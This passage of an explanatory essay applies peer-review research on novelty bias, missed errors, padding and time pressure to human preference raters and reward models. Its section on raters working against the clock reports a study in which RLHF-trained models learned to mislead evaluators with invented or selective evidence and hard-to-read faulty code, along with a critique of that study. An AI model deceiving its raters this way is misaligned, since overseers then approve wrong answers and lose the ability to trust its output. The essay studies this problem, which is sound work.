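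The evidence for a penalty on risky work also has weaknesses. Azoulay and Greenblatt had no access to reviewers' scores, and a grant may end because the researcher never applied to renew it. A risky project that failed may also leave nothing worth renewing. Adjusting for the number and quality of papers from the first grant reduced some of the penalties but didn't eliminate them. Azoulay and Greenblatt present their results as correlations and don't claim that risk caused the lower renewal rates.

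Three of the four measures have no close counterpart in AI feedback, because a rater doesn't know an answer's later impact or its author's earlier work. The closest counterpart is the measure of whether a topic stands out from the rest of its field, which showed the smallest penalty. In the abstract of a later version, Azoulay and Greenblatt report that the penalty is sharper for new investigators. A chatbot's answer also comes without a track record, so if reputation protects risky work, the answer lacks that protection.

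### Journals that accept more novel papers

The best evidence against a general dislike of novelty comes from journals. Teplitskiy and colleagues obtained the review records of 27,323 manuscripts submitted to 49 journals, two in biology (*Cell* and *Cell Reports*) and 47 in the physical sciences. The average acceptance rate was 32%. The journals accepted the most novel fifth of the manuscripts 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth, but they accepted the most conventional fifth 19.9 points more often than the least conventional fifth.

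These two results are compatible because a paper can be both very novel and very conventional. For every pair of journals in a manuscript's reference list, Teplitskiy and colleagues calculated how often other papers cite the two together, compared with chance. They ranked the pairs from most unusual to most common, then measured the manuscript's novelty by the pair a tenth of the way along the ranking and its conventionality by the pair in the middle.

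Suppose a paper cites one article from each of ten journals. Nine are heart disease journals that researchers often cite together, and one is about textile engineering. The ten journals form 45 pairs, and the 9 that include the textile journal are strange. In a ranking from strangest to most ordinary, the pair a tenth of the way along is one of those 9, so the paper is novel, and the middle pair is ordinary, so the paper is also conventional. If five of the journals were about heart disease and five about textiles, 25 of the 45 pairs would cross the two fields. The middle pair would then be strange too, so the paper would still be novel but no longer conventional.

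Papers that put a surprising element in a familiar setting generally did best. Lacking the familiar setting hurt a paper about three times as much as novelty helped it. *Cell* was the exception, as it favoured less conventional papers. Teplitskiy and colleagues also found that papers citing many different journals for their length tended to do worse.

The preference for novelty came more from editors than from reviewers. Editors sent the most novel fifth of submissions out for review 5.6 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth. They also accepted the most novel papers 7.0 points more often, even when reviewers had been equally positive, and at *Cell* this gap was 18.1 points. Reviewers' recommendations were not strongly related to novelty, except in the physical science journals, where the most novel papers were 5.8 points more likely to get a positive recommendation. Preference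 raters normally have no editor above them, so the reviewers' near neutrality is a better guide to how raters behave than the acceptance rates are.

Reviewers also didn't disagree more about novel work than about other work. Teplitskiy and colleagues found about the same amount of disagreement over manuscripts at every level of novelty, and the scores Boudreau and colleagues collected varied no more for novel proposals than for others. A developer who looks for unusual answers among those that raters disagree on might therefore miss many of them.

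The main weakness of the journal study is that it lacks many of the rejected papers. Teplitskiy and colleagues needed published reference lists to measure novelty, so they could seldom include unpublished manuscripts. For *Cell*, they failed to find a published version of 46.1% of the rejected manuscripts but only 4.9% of the accepted ones. If novel papers have more trouble than other rejected papers finding a second journal, they would be missing more often, and the study would overstate how well novel work fared. The researchers also checked some *Cell* submissions for which they had the original manuscript, and novelty predicted acceptance there too. Such a check cannot include papers that scientists never wrote or submitted because they expected a rejection.

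A reference list is also a poor guide to whether a paper contradicts what its readers believe. A paper presenting Marilyn vos Savant's solution to the Monty Hall problem could have had an ordinary reference list. The journal study shows that reviewers tolerate new combinations of familiar material, but it provides little evidence about how they treat unwelcome conclusions.

### Presenting a new idea

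Reviewers may also judge the same work differently depending on how its authors describe it. In *Examining the Cognitive Gap Between Authors and Peer Reviewers*, Yang and Zhang (2026) collected 15,328 *Nature Communications* papers and their published reviews. They used a language model to find sentences in each introduction that promoted the paper's contribution, and compared these with what reviewers wrote about its novelty. They measured each paper's novelty from its references, using the same kind of measure as the study of 49 journals.

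Authors and reviewers both paid more attention to new results than to new theories or methods, though reviewers took a broader view. Highly novel papers got more positive comments on their novelty when their authors promoted them more strongly. For moderately novel papers, stronger promotion went with more disagreement among reviewers about how new the work was, but it made little difference when a paper was clearly very novel or clearly not.

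All these papers had passed review, so Yang and Zhang cannot tell whether the same language would have got a rejected paper accepted. Researchers with a real breakthrough may also find it easier to write confidently. Still, the pattern suggests that reviewers don't always recognise novelty without being told. If raters are similar, pointing out that an answer departs from the usual view, and explaining why, should get it a higher rating than giving the same conclusion without comment. Confident claims of originality may also raise the ratings of wrong answers.

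### Unwelcome results get a closer look

A judge who dislikes a paper's conclusion may mark the paper down for that alone, or may check it more carefully and lower the score for faults they would have missed in a paper they agreed with. The manuscripts in Mahoney's study contained an unintended mistake. About 70% of the reviewers who disagreed with the results noticed it, compared with about a quarter of those who agreed.

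Emerson, Warme and colleagues (2010) tested this in *Testing for the Presence of Positive-Outcome Bias in Peer Review*. They wrote two versions of a fabricated clinical trial, one in which the treatment made a difference and one in which it didn't. According to *Positive-outcome bias in peer review*, a short summary from the European Association of Science Editors, 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals each judged one version. *Journal bias*, a Science News report on a talk by the senior author, adds that the methods sections were identical and that each version contained five planted errors that a careful reviewer could find.

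About 97% of the reviewers recommended publishing the version with a positive result, and 80% recommended publishing the version that showed no difference. Global Family Doctor's *Positive outcome bias in peer review of journal submissions* quotes figures showing that reviewers found an average of 0.85 errors in the no-difference version and 0.41 in the positive one. They also scored the no-difference version's methods lower, at 7.53 compared with 8.24, even though the methods were equally good.

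This is indirect evidence about unconventional work, because a trial that finds no difference is more disappointing than unorthodox. But it does show that reviewers' attention depends on the result, and that they miss most errors either way. Each version contained five errors, and reviewers caught about 17% of them when the trial found no difference and 8% when it found one.

Suppose a preference rater compares a popular wrong answer with a correct unusual one. At the rates in this experiment, the rater would miss a given mistake in the popular answer about 92% of the time, and would be twice as likely to notice a small flaw, such as a skipped step or a wrong date, in the unusual answer as in the popular one. Both could lead the rater to prefer the wrong answer. Closer scrutiny would help the unusual answer only if the rater could finish checking it and see that its conclusion holds.

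### Faults count for more than merits

New work often has obvious gaps alongside its promise, so it should score lower if reviewers give more weight to faults than to merits. Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021), in *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, studied how reviewers react to one another's scores. In two grant competitions, 369 reviewers scored 97 proposals. The researchers then showed them a range of invented scores, presented as other reviewers' scores, and let them change their own.

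Compared with evaluators who saw scores like their own, those who saw lower scores reduced their own by an average of 0.76 points, while those who saw higher scores raised theirs by only 0.45. Lane and colleagues also asked evaluators in the second competition to explain their decisions. After seeing lower scores, they mostly wrote about the proposal itself and often mentioned new weaknesses. After seeing higher or similar scores, they were more likely to write that they trusted their first judgement or agreed with the others.

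The difference between the two reactions is less certain than these averages suggest, because an evaluator who gave a very high score can only see lower ones, and the reverse is true of a very low score. When Lane and colleagues kept only the middling scores, where evaluators could see either higher or lower ones, the changes were 0.63 points down and 0.56 up. That gap is small enough to be due to chance. Adjusting for the evaluator's original score widened it to 0.66 against 0.50, but the difference was still not clear.

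Most preference raters work alone and don't see each other's scores, so this effect would matter mainly where a company lets raters discuss their choices. Carnes and Pier found that discussion made NIH reviewers on the same panel agree more. If Lane and colleagues are right, the panel may reach that agreement by moving towards its most critical members.

Gallo and Schmaling (2022), in *Peer review*, studied how much weight individual reviewers give to faults. They had 605 experienced grant reviewers read two short summaries of research proposals, like those a colleague might read out at a panel meeting. One summary described no weaknesses, and the other described a risky method, an inexperienced lead researcher, or both. Every summary described the work's innovativeness in the same way.

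The risky proposal got a worse overall score from 65% of reviewers when the weakness was the researcher, 79% when it was the method and 88% when it was both. Riskier proposals also got more scattered scores. On the NIH scale, where 1 is best and 9 is worst, each point worse on innovation multiplied the odds of a worse overall score by 2.24 when the proposal had no weaknesses. When the method was risky, that factor fell to about 0.85 (2.24 × 0.38), so a good innovation score no longer brought a better overall one.

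Gallo and Schmaling's experiment suggests that originality earns credit mainly when a reviewer sees nothing else to worry about. Unsurprisingly, reviewers preferred a proposal without weaknesses to one with them. The experiment didn't include a proposal that wasn't innovative, which would have shown how much reviewers value innovation. The summaries also described the risks in more detail than the benefits, and fewer than one in ten of the people contacted completed the survey.

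A weakness in one part of a proposal may also lower the scores for the other parts. In *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review*, which used the same kind of summaries, reviewers seemed to rate innovation lower when the method or the researcher was weak, even though the text on innovation hadn't changed. This effect is probably modest, because the median innovation score stayed the same in the experiment by Gallo and Schmaling.

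### The size and shape of the penalty

Three of these studies randomly varied the treatment or the result and kept the rest of the paper the same. In all three, reviewers marked papers down, whether for an alternative remedy, a result that contradicted their theory, or a treatment that didn't work. The studies that measured novelty in real submissions disagree. Very novel proposals lost points at one medical school, while novel NIH grants and novel journal papers did slightly better than others. The simplest explanation is that reviewers penalise work for contradicting what they believe or hope, and much less for being new. This is an inference, because no study has yet tested both on the same papers.

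When reviewers penalise novelty, they seem to penalise only the most novel work. The medical school proposals lost points only when they were among the most novel, and journals rejected papers that had little conventional material around the new part. The two studies measured novelty differently, so they don't show a common threshold where the penalty begins. In both studies, though, moderately unusual work faced little penalty. Fitting a straight line across all levels of novelty would hide this pattern, because it would spread the penalty for a few very unusual papers over all the others.

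The size of the penalty is much less certain than its shape. Suppose that preference raters treated answers as the medical school's evaluators treated proposals, and that they compared an unusual answer with an equally good ordinary one. If a single score has random error with a standard deviation of 1.7 points, and the errors in the two scores are independent, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of 1.7 × √2, or about 2.4. The probability of preferring the ordinary answer is then

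P = Φ(penalty / 2.4)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With the unadjusted penalty of 0.25 points, raters would choose the ordinary answer 54% of the time. With the adjusted penalty of 2.67 points, they would choose it 87% of the time. In a Bradley-Terry model, these figures correspond to reward gaps of about 0.17 and 1.9. At β = 1, training would multiply the odds of the unusual answer by 0.85 in the first case and by 0.15 in the second.

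The larger figure compares the most novel proposal with the least novel one, so it is an extreme case even if the adjustments are right. The journal reviewers' neutrality suggests a gap near zero for answers that only combine familiar ideas in a new way. The fake-paper studies suggest a larger gap for answers that contradict what raters believe, but they are too few and too small to estimate it reliably.

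## When is a low mark for an unusual answer a mistake?

Marking an answer down for contradicting accepted beliefs can be good judgement. Most claims that contradict what informed people believe are wrong, and a chatbot answer that surprises everyone often contains an error. A rater who can't check such answers properly and marks them all down may be right far more often than wrong.

### How good the check has to be

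Suppose that, for some type of question, 20% of unusual answers and 80% of usual answers are correct. A rater checks each answer separately, and the check gives the right verdict 70% of the time, whether the answer is correct or not.

Out of 100 unusual answers, 20 are correct, and 14 of those pass the check. Of the 80 wrong ones, 24 also pass, so only 14 of the 38 that pass are correct, or 37%. Out of 100 usual answers, 80 are correct, and 24 of those fail the check. Of the 20 wrong ones, 14 also fail, so a usual answer that fails is still correct 63% of the time (24 of 38). A rational rater who sees the unusual answer pass and the usual one fail should therefore prefer the usual one.

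| How often the check is right | Chance that an unusual answer is correct if it passes | Chance that a usual answer is correct if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 70% | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 95% | 0.83 | 0.17 |

The order flips once the check is right more than 80% of the time. When the two base rates add up to 100%, as they do here, the check has to be right more often than the usual answer is. If 95% of usual answers and 5% of unusual ones were correct, the check would have to be right more than 95% of the time.

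Below that point, the rater always picks the usual answer over the unusual one, whatever the result of the check, even when the usual answer is wrong and the unusual one is right. This is underrewarding, because the rater would score the correct unusual answer higher after a full check. A weak check is enough to cause it, even if the rater has no prejudice against unusual answers.

Choosing the usual answer is also the best the rater can do. When exactly one of the two answers is correct, a rater who always chooses the usual one is right 94% of the time, compared with 70% for a rater who goes by the check alone and tosses a coin when both answers get the same result.

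### The argument over homeopathy

Critics made a similar objection to the experiment by Resch, Ernst and Garrow, in which reviewers rated a trial as less important when the treatment was homeopathic. Ernst summarised the experiment in *Are reviewers biased against unconventional therapies?*, and Green then complained that it had primed reviewers by advertising one treatment as unconventional. This seems mistaken, because the reviewers didn't know they were in an experiment. Green also asked whether the treatment made scientific sense, which is harder to dismiss.

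Suppose a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a treatment that works and a 5% chance of a false positive. If half of all tested treatments work, 94% of positive results are correct, but if only one in a thousand works, fewer than 2% are. A contributor to the medical blog Science-Based Medicine used this reasoning to defend what homeopaths call "plausibility bias". A common homeopathic dilution leaves one part in 10⁶⁰ of the original substance, so if the remedy worked, much of chemistry and physics would have to be wrong. The contributor wanted evidence for homeopathy comparable to the evidence against it. The claim that bacteria cause many stomach ulcers also seemed implausible at first, but it contradicted no physical law, so it needed much less evidence.

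Not knowing how something could work is a weaker reason for doubt than having good grounds to think it can't. Turner (2017), in *Evaluating the UK House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's position*, criticised a parliamentary committee for confusing the two. The committee agreed that homeopathy was scientifically implausible but gave this little weight, because doctors have used some effective treatments before anyone understood them. Turner replied that the committee's own claims were evidence against the treatment, not just an admission that its mechanism was unknown. Preference raters can make the opposite mistake when they assume a solution is wrong because they don't recognise its method. They have only failed to see how the method works, which is a poor reason to think it doesn't.

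The experiment can't show whether the reviewers of the sulphur trial were biased, because nobody asked them how likely they thought the result was to be true. They lowered only their overall rating, which Watts took as a sign of gut dislike. But a reviewer could find nothing wrong with the trial and still doubt its result, although a reviewer with such doubts might have been expected to lower the separate score for reliability too.

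### Justified discounts and bias

A discount is justified when it matches how often such answers turn out to be wrong. Any discount beyond that is bias. In the example, 20% of unusual answers and 80% of usual ones are correct, so an unusual answer starts with log-odds of ln(0.2/0.8), or −1.39, and a usual answer with +1.39, a difference of 2.77. A check that is right with probability a raises an answer's log-odds by ln(a/(1 − a)) if the answer passes and lowers them by the same amount if it fails. If the check is 70% accurate, a pass for the unusual answer and a fail for the usual one shift the difference by 1.69, so the usual answer stays ahead. At 95% accuracy they shift it by 5.89, which puts the unusual answer ahead.

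Now suppose the rater believes that only 5% of unusual answers are correct, when the true figure is 20%. The gap grows to 4.33, and the check has to be right about 90% of the time to close it. If the check is right only 85% of the time, an unusual answer that passes is more likely to be correct than a usual one that fails (59% versus 41%). The rater will still choose the usual answer, and this time that is a mistake.

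If the check is right less than 80% of the time, though, the biased rater and the unbiased one make exactly the same choices between usual and unusual answers, so we can't tell from their preference data which one is biased. We can detect bias only when raters can check answers well, or when they keep marking an answer down after learning that it is correct.

In peer review, researchers seldom know the base rates. Boudreau and colleagues concede that the discount for very novel proposals may have been justified. They still think bias is more likely, partly because evaluators' scores for novel proposals were no more scattered than their scores for other proposals. Novel research has more varied outcomes, so accurate evaluators should have given it more scattered scores. This is weak evidence, because a justified discount that all evaluators share would also lower the scores without spreading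 them out. To settle the question, someone would have to find out how the proposals turned out, but Boudreau and colleagues note that a project's true quality is hard to establish even after the research is done.

The low marks reviewers gave to unwelcome results in Mahoney's experiment look more like bias. A surprising result is some evidence of a hidden flaw in the method, but these reviewers had far weaker grounds for certainty than chemists have about extreme dilutions.

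### Why finished work can persuade sceptics

A judge's prior beliefs matter less once there are results to look at. In *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research*, Gross and Bergstrom (2021) use this to argue that grant review and journal review push scientists towards different questions.

One model of peer review assumes that scientists value research for changing beliefs. Under this model, the value of a planned experiment is the probability of each possible result times the value of the change in belief it would cause, added up over all the results. The total depends on whose probabilities are used and whose beliefs would change.

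A scientist who wants to publish chooses experiments using both her own probabilities and her peers' beliefs. If she is confident of a result that they doubt, she expects to surprise them, so the experiment looks valuable to her. Once she has run it, they can see the result and don't have to trust her hunch. Grant reviewers have to decide before the experiment is run, using their own probabilities. They expect it to confirm what they already think, so her private confidence doesn't help her.

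Gross and Bergstrom illustrate this with an experiment that would settle whether there is life on Mars. Suppose 70% of scientists are sure there is none and 30% are equally sure there is. Learning the answer is worth 1 to those who were wrong and 0 to the rest. A scientist who is sure there is life expects to change the minds of 70% of her colleagues, so the published result is worth 0.7 to her. A grant reviewer who considers only what he would learn values the experiment at 0, whichever side he is on, because he expects to be proved right. If reviewers think about the whole community instead, 70% of them value it at 0.3 and 30% at 0.7, for an average of 0.42.

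Even finished work can't persuade people who are almost certain that a claim is false, because they will dismiss a surprising result as a fluke. If the result is as convincing as a pass on the 95% check, someone who gave the claim a 20% chance will raise that to 83%, but someone who gave it a 1% chance will raise it to only 16%. In Gross and Bergstrom's model, a scientist who wants to publish does best by challenging a belief that her peers hold strongly but not completely.

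This could help explain why the most novel proposals lost points at a medical school while journals accepted the most novel papers more often. It also fits a survey, cited by Gross and Bergstrom, of scientists who had received fast-track grants for COVID-19 research. In that survey, 44% said they would pursue hypotheses that others thought unlikely if they had steady funding with no constraints on its use.

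Gross and Bergstrom modelled which projects scientists choose, not how reviewers score them, and at the journals mainly editors favoured novel papers. Gross and Bergstrom also assume that everyone agrees on how to interpret a given result, though they acknowledge that in heated controversies reviewers may favour results that support their own beliefs. Mahoney's reviewers had finished results in front of them and still marked down the ones they disliked.

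### Answers that include their own proof

A preference rater judges finished work, but an answer may state a claim without supporting it. The rater must then rely mostly on the base rate, which is how often unusual answers are correct, much as a reviewer does with a grant proposal. A demonstration that the rater can check can outweigh a low base rate.

The Jacobian conjecture, which dates in its current form from 1939, is about polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. It says that if a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map can always be reversed by another polynomial map. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample found with the AI model Claude Fable 5. Smithsonian's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reproduces the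 map, which sends (x, y, z) to the three numbers

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

The points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all go to (−1/4, 0, 0), so the result doesn't determine the starting point. A reader can check this by hand and use a computer algebra program to confirm that the determinant is −2 everywhere.

There were good reasons to doubt the claim before checking it. Li Jia (2026) noted in a Chinese news report on the counterexample that earlier announced disproofs had turned out to be flawed. In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, Cook asked Claude what mathematicians had believed before the counterexample, and Claude answered that no counterexample existed. Aragon's *One Tiny Map* describes an AI model that first rejected the news because claimed solutions to famous problems almost always turn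 out to be wrong. The model then computed the determinant, tried the three points and changed its answer.

This is only an anecdote, but both steps were reasonable. If one such claim in a thousand is true, and the check is wrong one time in a million, a claim that passes is about 99.9% likely to be true.

Other proofs are much harder to check. AI also disproved the unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Schneier's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*, most mathematicians expected the conjecture to hold and had tried to prove it, and the counterexample relies on algebraic number theory, a distant field. A rater without that background would have to take even a complete proof on trust.

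So Gross and Bergstrom's argument applies to human feedback only to the extent that a given rater can follow the demonstration. The advice and explanations that human raters still judge rarely include anything as easy to verify as the Jacobian counterexample.

### Sensible for one answer, costly in training

Someone who needs one answer now should take the base rate into account. A developer collecting preference data also needs to know which unusual answers are correct. If raters' checks are right 70% of the time and the raters weigh the base rate correctly, they will prefer the usual answer in every comparison with an unusual one. Correct and incorrect unusual answers then get identical labels, so the reward model can learn to mark down unusual answers but can't learn which ones are correct.

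Suppose the raters ignored the base rate and relied only on their checks, tossing a coin when both answers passed or both failed. A correct unusual answer would then beat a randomly chosen usual answer 54% of the time, and a wrong unusual answer would do so 34% of the time. More individual labels would be wrong, but with enough labels a reward model could begin to distinguish correct unusual answers from wrong ones.

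The loss is clearer with a panel. Suppose eleven raters check the same unusual answer independently and eight find that it passes, about as many as one would expect if it is correct. Combining all eleven checks with the 20% base rate, counted once, gives about a 95% chance that the answer is correct. But each of the eight who saw it pass, judging alone, gives it only a 37% chance, so if all eleven vote on their own judgement, they reject it unanimously. *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (1996) makes the related point that even when all voters want the same outcome, it may not be rational for all of them to vote for what seems best on their own information. The panel example assumes that the raters' errors are independent.

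Training may also count the base rate twice, because the starting model already gives unusual answers rarely and raters then mark them down for being unusual. The model's tendency reflects how often people write an answer rather than how often it is right, but answers that people rarely write will often be less likely to be right.

Base rates can also go out of date. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in mathematics, describes a project that used AI to screen 700 conjectures listed as open. Experts counted 13 as addressed, five by apparently new solutions and eight by solutions already in the literature. That result would have given a rater good reason to be sceptical the next time an AI claimed a solution, although it isn't the share of AI's claims that were correct. AI has since settled much harder problems. A reward model trained on sceptical raters' labels would keep marking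 down a better model's answers as much as before until the developer collected new labels.

Research on automatic checking provides evidence that rejecting correct answers harms training. *TinyV* (2025) reports that a checking program had marked many correct answers in a mathematics dataset as wrong, mostly because of differences in language, formatting or notation. Reducing these errors improved training. The errors arose because the program was poor at recognising correct answers in an unexpected form, not because it held beliefs about unusual answers.

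A developer may also have reason to value a correct unusual answer more than a correct usual one, because the model would probably have given the usual one anyway. Boudreau and colleagues similarly suggest that a research funder might sensibly accept worse results on average for a better chance of an exceptional one, but they doubt that evaluators can tell in advance which projects offer that chance.

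## What happens when judges have little time?

An unusual answer is probably wrong, so a rater has good reason to favour it only after checking it carefully, which takes time. Peer reviewers spend much longer on each judgement than preference raters do, yet they miss most of the serious errors that researchers insert in papers to test them.

### Planted errors

The Peer Review Congress's *1997 Abstracts* (1997) describe a trial in which Godlee, Gale and Martyn took a paper that a weekly medical journal had accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on a median of two weaknesses, and nobody found more than five. Reviewers did about equally well whether or not they knew who had written the paper, had to sign their reports, or knew they were in a study.

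Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues wrote a paper about a fictitious migraine trial, with ten major errors, and sent it to the reviewers of an emergency medicine journal (*Who reviews the reviewers?*, 1998). About two thirds of the 203 who replied didn't notice that the results failed to support the conclusions.

The largest of these studies, *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), involved 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, and three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. Between 418 and 522 of them reviewed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on weaknesses in peer review. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about three in ten. A short training course that some reviewers took after the first paper made little difference.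 The error they caught most often was biased randomisation, where patients were put into groups in a way that favoured one treatment, but fewer than 40% of the reviewers who didn't reject a paper noticed it.

Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers found only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in real reports of randomised trials.

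Counting reported errors also understates what some reviewers see. In a letter to *Times Higher Education*, a reviewer who had unknowingly taken part in a *BMJ* test recalled listing three fatal flaws and offering to look for more if the editors wanted a fuller report. But stopping early can't explain the whole shortfall. Reviewers who have decided to reject a paper have the most reason to stop, yet in the study by Schroter and colleagues they reported more errors than the others.

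A journal can partly make up for this by using several reviewers. If each has an independent 30% chance of catching an error, at least one of three will catch it 66% of the time, and the editor can act on that one report. A majority of the three will catch it only 22% of the time. Preference datasets usually combine ratings by majority vote or averaging, so a rater who spots the mistake in a popular answer is likely to be outvoted by two who don't.

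### Padding a review

Judges who can't check everything may rely on what is easy to see, such as length. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023), Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues tested this at the NeurIPS 2022 conference by asking people to rate reviews of papers. The researchers chose ten reviews and made a longer version of each without adding information. For example, they copied the paper's abstract into the summary, repeated the summary under other headings and wrote out the multiple-choice answers as sentences. The average length rose from 268 words to 755.

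The researchers then gave each of 458 evaluators one review, either the original or the padded version, chosen at random. On a scale from 1 to 7, the padded reviews averaged 4.29 and the originals 3.73. If one evaluator read the padded version and another read the original, the padded one got the higher score 64% of the time, with ties broken at random. The largest gap was on whether the review covered everything it should, but evaluators also thought the padded versions were better supported and more constructive.

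Judges have some reason to go by length. *On the peer review reports* (2023) found preliminary evidence that papers with longer review reports are later cited more often. Longer reviews may be more thorough on average. But length misleads judges when the extra words are padding, or when a complete answer needs only a line, such as "No, 7 × 13" in reply to someone asking whether 91 is prime.

If raters chose padded answers 64% of the time, a Bradley-Terry model would add about 0.58 to the reward for words that contribute nothing. The effect on raters could be smaller. Each evaluator saw only one version of a review, while a rater who compares a short answer with a padded one may notice the repetition. The evaluators were also volunteers who knew they were in an experiment and hadn't reviewed the paper themselves. Padding might have influenced people who knew the paper well less.

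Authors had a different bias, toward reviews that favored their own papers. Goldberg and colleagues compared reviews of similar length and quality and found that authors scored those recommending acceptance 1.4 points higher than those recommending rejection. Paid raters have no paper at stake, but people who rate a chatbot's answers to their own questions may have a similar interest in being told they are right.

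### Hours for a paper, minutes for a comparison

Reviewers took about two hours per paper in a *BMJ* trial of reviewer training, apparently the one Schroter and colleagues analysed. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a systematic review, gives averages of 117 minutes for trained reviewers and 109 minutes for the rest. Individual times varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 70 minutes.

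None of these trials randomly assigned reviewers different amounts of time, so they show what reviewers miss in the time they choose to spend, but not how many more errors they would find in a third hour. Some misses probably aren't due to haste, because a reviewer who doesn't know why a method of randomisation is biased won't see the problem however long they look.

Raters spend minutes or seconds on each judgment. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people each compared 60 pairs of stories, rating them on six qualities. The stories were about 450 words long, and the median time per pair was 5.2 minutes. At 240 words a minute, a typical reading speed, reading both stories takes nearly four minutes and leaves less than a minute and a half to judge them. The fastest rater had a median of 108 seconds per pair. Reading both stories in that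 time would require a speed of 500 words a minute and leave no time to judge them. The researchers found no sign of erratic rushing, though, because this rater kept a steady pace.

In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked AI-suggested annotations and could correct them. They spent an average of 54 seconds on an item when the suggestion was wrong and 55 seconds when it was right. They didn't slow down for the mistakes, perhaps because people take extra care only once they suspect something is wrong.

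### Approving wrong answers against the clock

The best-known experiment on raters with a time limit comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). People judged a model's answers before and after it was trained with a reward that was based on human judgements or designed to imitate them. In one task, 35 freelancers saw a question about a long passage, two possible answers, and the model's argument for the one it chose. They had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it and write their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

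| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, reward based on judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passage questions, reward based on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely improved the answers' accuracy, but people approved them more often. The trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and used invented or selective evidence more convincingly. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

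*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) casts doubt on the training part of this result. Chandna and colleagues found that the original code cut the passages so short during training that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable, and that the reward model never saw the passage at all. A model trained this way can't learn to answer correctly, so it may learn to sound convincing instead. When they fixed these problems and used a newer model, training raised its accuracy from 49% to 72%. They tested only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the part with human evaluators. They accept that training on human feedback can give models an incentive to mislead people, but think the original experiment exaggerated the effect.

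Their criticism mostly doesn't affect the "before training" column. Even before the disputed training, people with three minutes approved over 40% of wrong answers. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (very roughly 3,750 words) and would take over 15 minutes to read, so the evaluators had to skim or search them, using the model's argument to decide where to look.

The same figures imply that evaluators also rejected many correct answers. Chandna and colleagues put the model's accuracy before training at about 52%. Evaluators misjudged 42.9% of all its answers in one setup and 40.8% in the other, so they must have rejected roughly 35–45% of the correct ones. This is an estimate because Wen and colleagues calculated the approval rates for wrong answers on a subset of the questions and counted an unsure evaluator as disagreeing. The experiment didn't vary the time limit, so we can't separate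 the effect of haste from the difficulty of the questions.

### A model of limited attention

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that raters respond to the full difference between two answers. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, replaces this with

log-odds of choosing an answer = default + attention × true difference

The true difference is how much better the rater would judge the answer to be after taking in everything relevant. Attention, which can't be negative, measures how strongly that difference affects the choice. The default is whatever pulls the rater towards one answer regardless of the true difference, such as its position on the screen, its format or a prior belief about which kind of answer tends to be right. If the default is 0 and attention is 1, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

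Xing bases the formula on the economic theory of rational inattention, though the theory doesn't fully prove it. In this theory, people weigh the value of choosing well against the effort of finding out more. When information is hard to get, a sensible person gathers less of it and relies more on what they already believe. A default against unusual answers may therefore reflect a reasonable base rate, a dislike of odd answers, or both.

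Suppose a correct unusual answer has a true advantage of 2 over the usual one, and the default contributes −0.8 to the log-odds that a rater prefers it. With attention of 1, the log-odds are −0.8 + 1 × 2 = 1.2, so the rater prefers the unusual answer 77% of the time. With attention of 0.25, the log-odds are −0.8 + 0.25 × 2 = −0.3, and the rater prefers it 43% of the time.

| Attention | Log-odds of choosing the unusual answer | Chance of choosing it |
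|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.8 | 31% |
| 0.25 | −0.3 | 43% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 55% |
| 1 | 1.2 | 77% |

The rater's beliefs and standards are the same in every row. When attention is below 0.4, most raters choose the worse answer, and a reward model trained on their choices scores it higher. At 0.25, the model would score the usual answer 0.3 higher than the unusual one, even though the unusual one is better by 2.

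The break-even level of attention is the size of the default divided by the true advantage, here 0.8/2 = 0.4. An unusual answer that is slightly better needs more attention to win than one that is much better. An unusual answer with a true advantage below 0.8 loses even at an attention of 1.

### Close answers and hidden differences

Raters can split almost evenly because two answers are about equally good, or because one is much better in a way that few of them notice. If there is no default, and one answer is better by 0.2 with attention at 1, the log-odds of choosing it are 0.2, so raters choose it 55% of the time. The result is the same if the answer is better by 2 but attention is only 0.1. A developer who sees only the labels can't tell these cases apart, and a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the labels estimates a gap of 0.2 in both.

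A default makes this worse. The 43% in the earlier example could also come from fully attentive raters with no default who thought the unusual answer was slightly worse. Xing proves that for any set of rewards and any levels of attention, some set of defaults fits the observed choices perfectly. More labels of the same kind or a larger reward model can't resolve this ambiguity, so the developer needs either other evidence or an assumption about attention and defaults.

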